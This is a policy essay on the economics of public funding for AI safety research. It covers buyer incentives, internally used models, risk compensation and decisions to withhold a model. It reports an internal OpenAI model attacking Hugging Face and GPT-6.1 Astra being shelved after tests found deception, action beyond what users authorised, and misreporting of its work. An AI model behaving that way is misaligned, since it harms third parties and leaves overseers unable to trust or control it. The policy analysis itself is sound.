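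Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop can buy one tool that catches refund errors and another that makes it harder for criminals to use the same model to work on a pathogen. Each costs £4,000 a year.

| | Refund errors | Pathogen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | £200,000 | £100 billion |
| Reduction in yearly probability | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | £10,000 | £1 million |
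| Shop's share of the harm | 90% | 0.001% |
| Value to the shop | £9,000 | £10 |

The shop will buy the first tool and ignore the second, although the second prevents 100 times as much expected harm.

The company that trains a model may have less incentive than its customers to prevent even ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for it, and the developer benefits from preventing such accidents only through the fees it can negotiate. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work. Governments therefore have a reason to fund research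 on the underlying models even if adoption is their only goal. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, for which the developer's incentive is likely to be even weaker.

The best reply to this argument is that the buyer's share isn't fixed. Courts can make firms pay for harm to outsiders, insurers can charge careless firms more, and a firm linked to a disaster may lose its customers. The shop's share wouldn't have to rise to 100% before it bought the second tool:

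break-even share = £4,000 / £1,000,000 = 0.4%

But 0.4% of £100 billion is £400 million. If everything the shop owns is worth £50 million, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court decides. Its share is then at most 0.05%, and the tool is worth at most £500 to it. Lawyers call a firm in this position "judgment-proof". Liability would work better on a frontier developer, which has far more to lose, though the damage from a bad enough catastrophe could exceed even a large developer's assets.

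Insurance could help with this problem. Trout notes that insurers sometimes inspect their customers, insist on precautions and pay for safety research (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). Insurance can also make customers more careless, because the insurer will cover the loss. Trout expects it to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since the market already gives firms some reason to avoid accidents that hurt their own customers. Major AI developers are unlikely to arrange this cover voluntarily, so Trout suggests requiring it by law, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from such a law.

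*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly proposes that firms running highly autonomous commercial AI agents be required to post financial guarantees in proportion to the harm the agents could do. A serious obstacle, according to the paper, is that insurers can't price extreme risks without reliable data, which they don't have for AI catastrophes.

Better liability and insurance rules could close much of the gap, but none of the six governments' safety programmes came with such rules. Canada's main AI bill died in Parliament, and Australia dropped its mandatory guardrails. Until a government changes the rules, buyers will bear almost none of the losses from a catastrophe, and research to prevent one will need another source of funding.

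### Models with no outside customers

The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that built them, and that competition might lead companies to offer less to outsiders. A government that asks hospitals and banks why they hesitate to use AI will not learn about these models.

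Internal models can also be more dangerous than the versions on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, sometimes in versions that comply with any request. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training another model, which no customer's chatbot can do. Regulators can learn about a public model from complaints, news stories and outside tests, but they learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them about an internal one. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, American regulators keep inspectors on site.

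For example, OpenAI found that an internal research model it had never put on the market was mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this duty takes effect when a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered the research model. Kwon and Casper found that new laws in California and New York do mention internal use but leave important terms, such as "extensively", undefined.

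One reply is that the laboratory is itself a customer, so it suffers too if an internal model damages its systems or attacks someone else. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which no buyer had to demand, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during the development of models that reach its highest risk level, whether or not the company plans to release them.

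However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company. It also wrote its own framework, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees it. The company has good reason to protect itself, but people outside it would bear most of the harm in a catastrophe. Britain's institute and the US centre partly address this problem by testing models before release, though they usually need the developer's permission.

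### Safer systems and more use

The third argument is that safety research can increase the total risk. Research that makes AI systems more reliable or easier to direct can lead people to use them more, or developers to build stronger ones sooner. The total risk rises if this extra exposure outweighs the reduction in risk from each use.

The usual historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed it in 2017, partly because it is hard to write down what people want an AI system to do. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, which brought in millions of users and a great deal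 of investment.

Safety research therefore probably sped up deployment in this case. It's much harder to say by how much, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and OpenAI might have found another way to make its models follow instructions. Tsoy still counts the method as an investment in safety, since it can teach a model to avoid abuse and refuse to help with misconduct.

Funders may struggle to tell whether they are paying for safety or ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed results from dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. For instance, a model that knows more will repeat fewer popular myths even if nobody has tried to make it safer. A developer can then present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. A rising score on these tests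 is therefore poor evidence that a safety grant worked, though the correlation doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, takes the argument further. It gives the example of a climber who would have fallen from four feet, but uses chalk to improve her grip and falls from much higher. If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, and failure is worse when the system is more powerful, then a safety measure that only delays the failure does harm. This follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that failure is inevitable is very strong. If the chalk might get the climber safely to the top, it could be well worth using. Small early failures can also teach developers how to avoid large ones.

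More recent work focuses on when safety research helps rather than whether it does. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because precise control over a model is also useful to malicious people. Its suggested remedies include research into preventing an AI takeover without giving anyone such precise control. It also proposes that alignment papers include a brief assessment of their potential for misuse, which a government could easily make a condition of its grants.

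*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. More safety research makes every later stage less dangerous. If the developer takes the extra computing power from serving customers, the arrival dates of stronger models don't change. If it takes the power from capability research, progress slows. Researchers then have more time to learn before each new level of ability, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risks of the current one. The effect of extra safety research on total risk therefore depends partly on which of these two uses the developer cuts.

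A break-even calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose firms give an AI agent a million tasks a year and expect ten serious accidents. As in the military example above, research halves the accident rate and reassured users triple their use:

change in total risk = change in use × change in risk per use = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

They now expect 15 accidents a year. Total risk would have stayed the same if use had only doubled, and a smaller increase would have reduced it. The benefits of the extra two million tasks may also outweigh the harm from five more accidents, so higher total risk isn't always a reason to regret the research.

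The best reply is that firms would have used unsafe systems anyway. The right comparison is with their use of the agent without the research, which might have grown well beyond today's level. If it had grown to 2.4 million tasks, firms would have had 24 accidents at the old rate. With the research they have 15, even though they use the agent more.

The evidence on adoption supports this reply for ordinary businesses, because employees' use of AI rose quickly while trust in it fell. If safety research has little effect on how much people use AI, it can't add much exposure either. A minister therefore can't dismiss the third argument on these grounds and also promise that safety research will greatly increase adoption. In the armed forces, however, proof of reliability could increase both use and exposure.

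Accidents don't always rise in proportion to use, although Tsoy's model and this example assume they do. A terrorist might need only one copy of a model, and an internal model could escape human control before it had any customers. For those dangers, halving the risk from each model matters more than how sales change. But if power companies and armies come to depend on AI, a system that goes wrong could do more damage.

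### When a finding is a reason not to deploy

Sometimes the most important finding of safety research is that nobody should release a particular model. According to the fourth argument, a government that wants more adoption will see this as a setback, so it will be slower to fund research that might lead to such a finding and slower to act on it.

The obvious reply is that people who want to sell AI also stop bad products. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for long tasks with little supervision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than earlier ones but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that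 tests had found more deception than in the previous model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

Either reason could explain OpenAI's decision to delay its model. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, and a researcher worried about loss of control would find the same behaviour alarming. OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as companies faced new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models.

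The company's actions in August are better evidence that it was worried about risk. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Customer complaints don't explain delaying a model that didn't exist yet, and the delay was expensive. Fear of lawsuits or another embarrassing attack might also have contributed. In September, Jain distinguished between models inside the company, which should be safe, and models for users, which had to meet "an extremely high bar". Cancelling a release protects customers, but it doesn't make a model safe for the company to use internally.

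GPT-6.1 Astra was an easy case because its faults would have annoyed customers. The two reasons lead to different decisions when customers like a model that endangers other people. Suppose a model would bring its users £500 million of benefits a year but adds a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is £1 billion a year, twice the benefits, so an official concerned with risk would block it. An official concerned only with adoption might consider that a catastrophe would put people off AI. If the lost use would cost the economy £200 billion, the expected loss is £200 million a year, which is less than the benefits, so this official would still approve the model.

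Competition can make it harder to hold back a model, because a company that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments have similar worries about rival countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, cooperation and the commercial value of reliable systems can all encourage it. OpenAI's decision is consistent with that.

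Neither reason helps much if nobody can act on what the research finds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research depends on a capacity to hold AI back. An evaluation that shows a model is unsafe prevents harm only if somebody can then delay the model or limit its use. Britain's institute has no such power. The US government used its own against Anthropic in June 2026 but published no test result to justify doing so. OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. For now, a company's own managers, who also have to think about sales, usually make that decision.

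### Weaknesses of the risk rationale

The most basic problem with the risk rationale is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the example of the online shop, the safeguard against a pathogen attack prevented £1 million of expected harm because it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by one in 100,000. If the true reduction is one in 100 million, the safeguard prevents only £1,000 of expected harm and isn't worth its £4,000 price. Two experts could easily disagree by that much, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the matter, so an official can justify almost any budget by choosing a suitable probability.

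Success is also hard to measure. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and research halves it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then:

- without the research: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%
- with the research: 0.995^10 ≈ 95%

Ten safe years are therefore nearly as likely without the programme as with it, so they provide the public with almost no evidence of whether it worked. Officials have to rely on indirect measures, and *Safetywashing* shows that one kind can badly mislead them.

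This problem may grow as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than research on new abilities, because safety is harder to measure. An AI agent can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and keep the fastest, but it can't do the same to make a model less likely to deceive people in ten years until somebody finds a trustworthy way to score that. A government that funds safety research to reduce risk therefore has a strong reason to fund better measurement, even though the results may not make any model safer for years.

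Finally, support could fade if no disaster comes. Governments and companies spent heavily to fix the millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the money had been wasted, although the repairs may have prevented the problems. In Britain and Canada, ministers recently became more concerned about AI after bad news, which suggests that their attention could fall again after a few quiet years.

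The adoption rationale might help in those years, because officials could still point to rising use of AI. But use has been rising quickly for reasons that have little to do with safety research, so a finance minister looking for savings could conclude from the same figures that the research was unnecessary.
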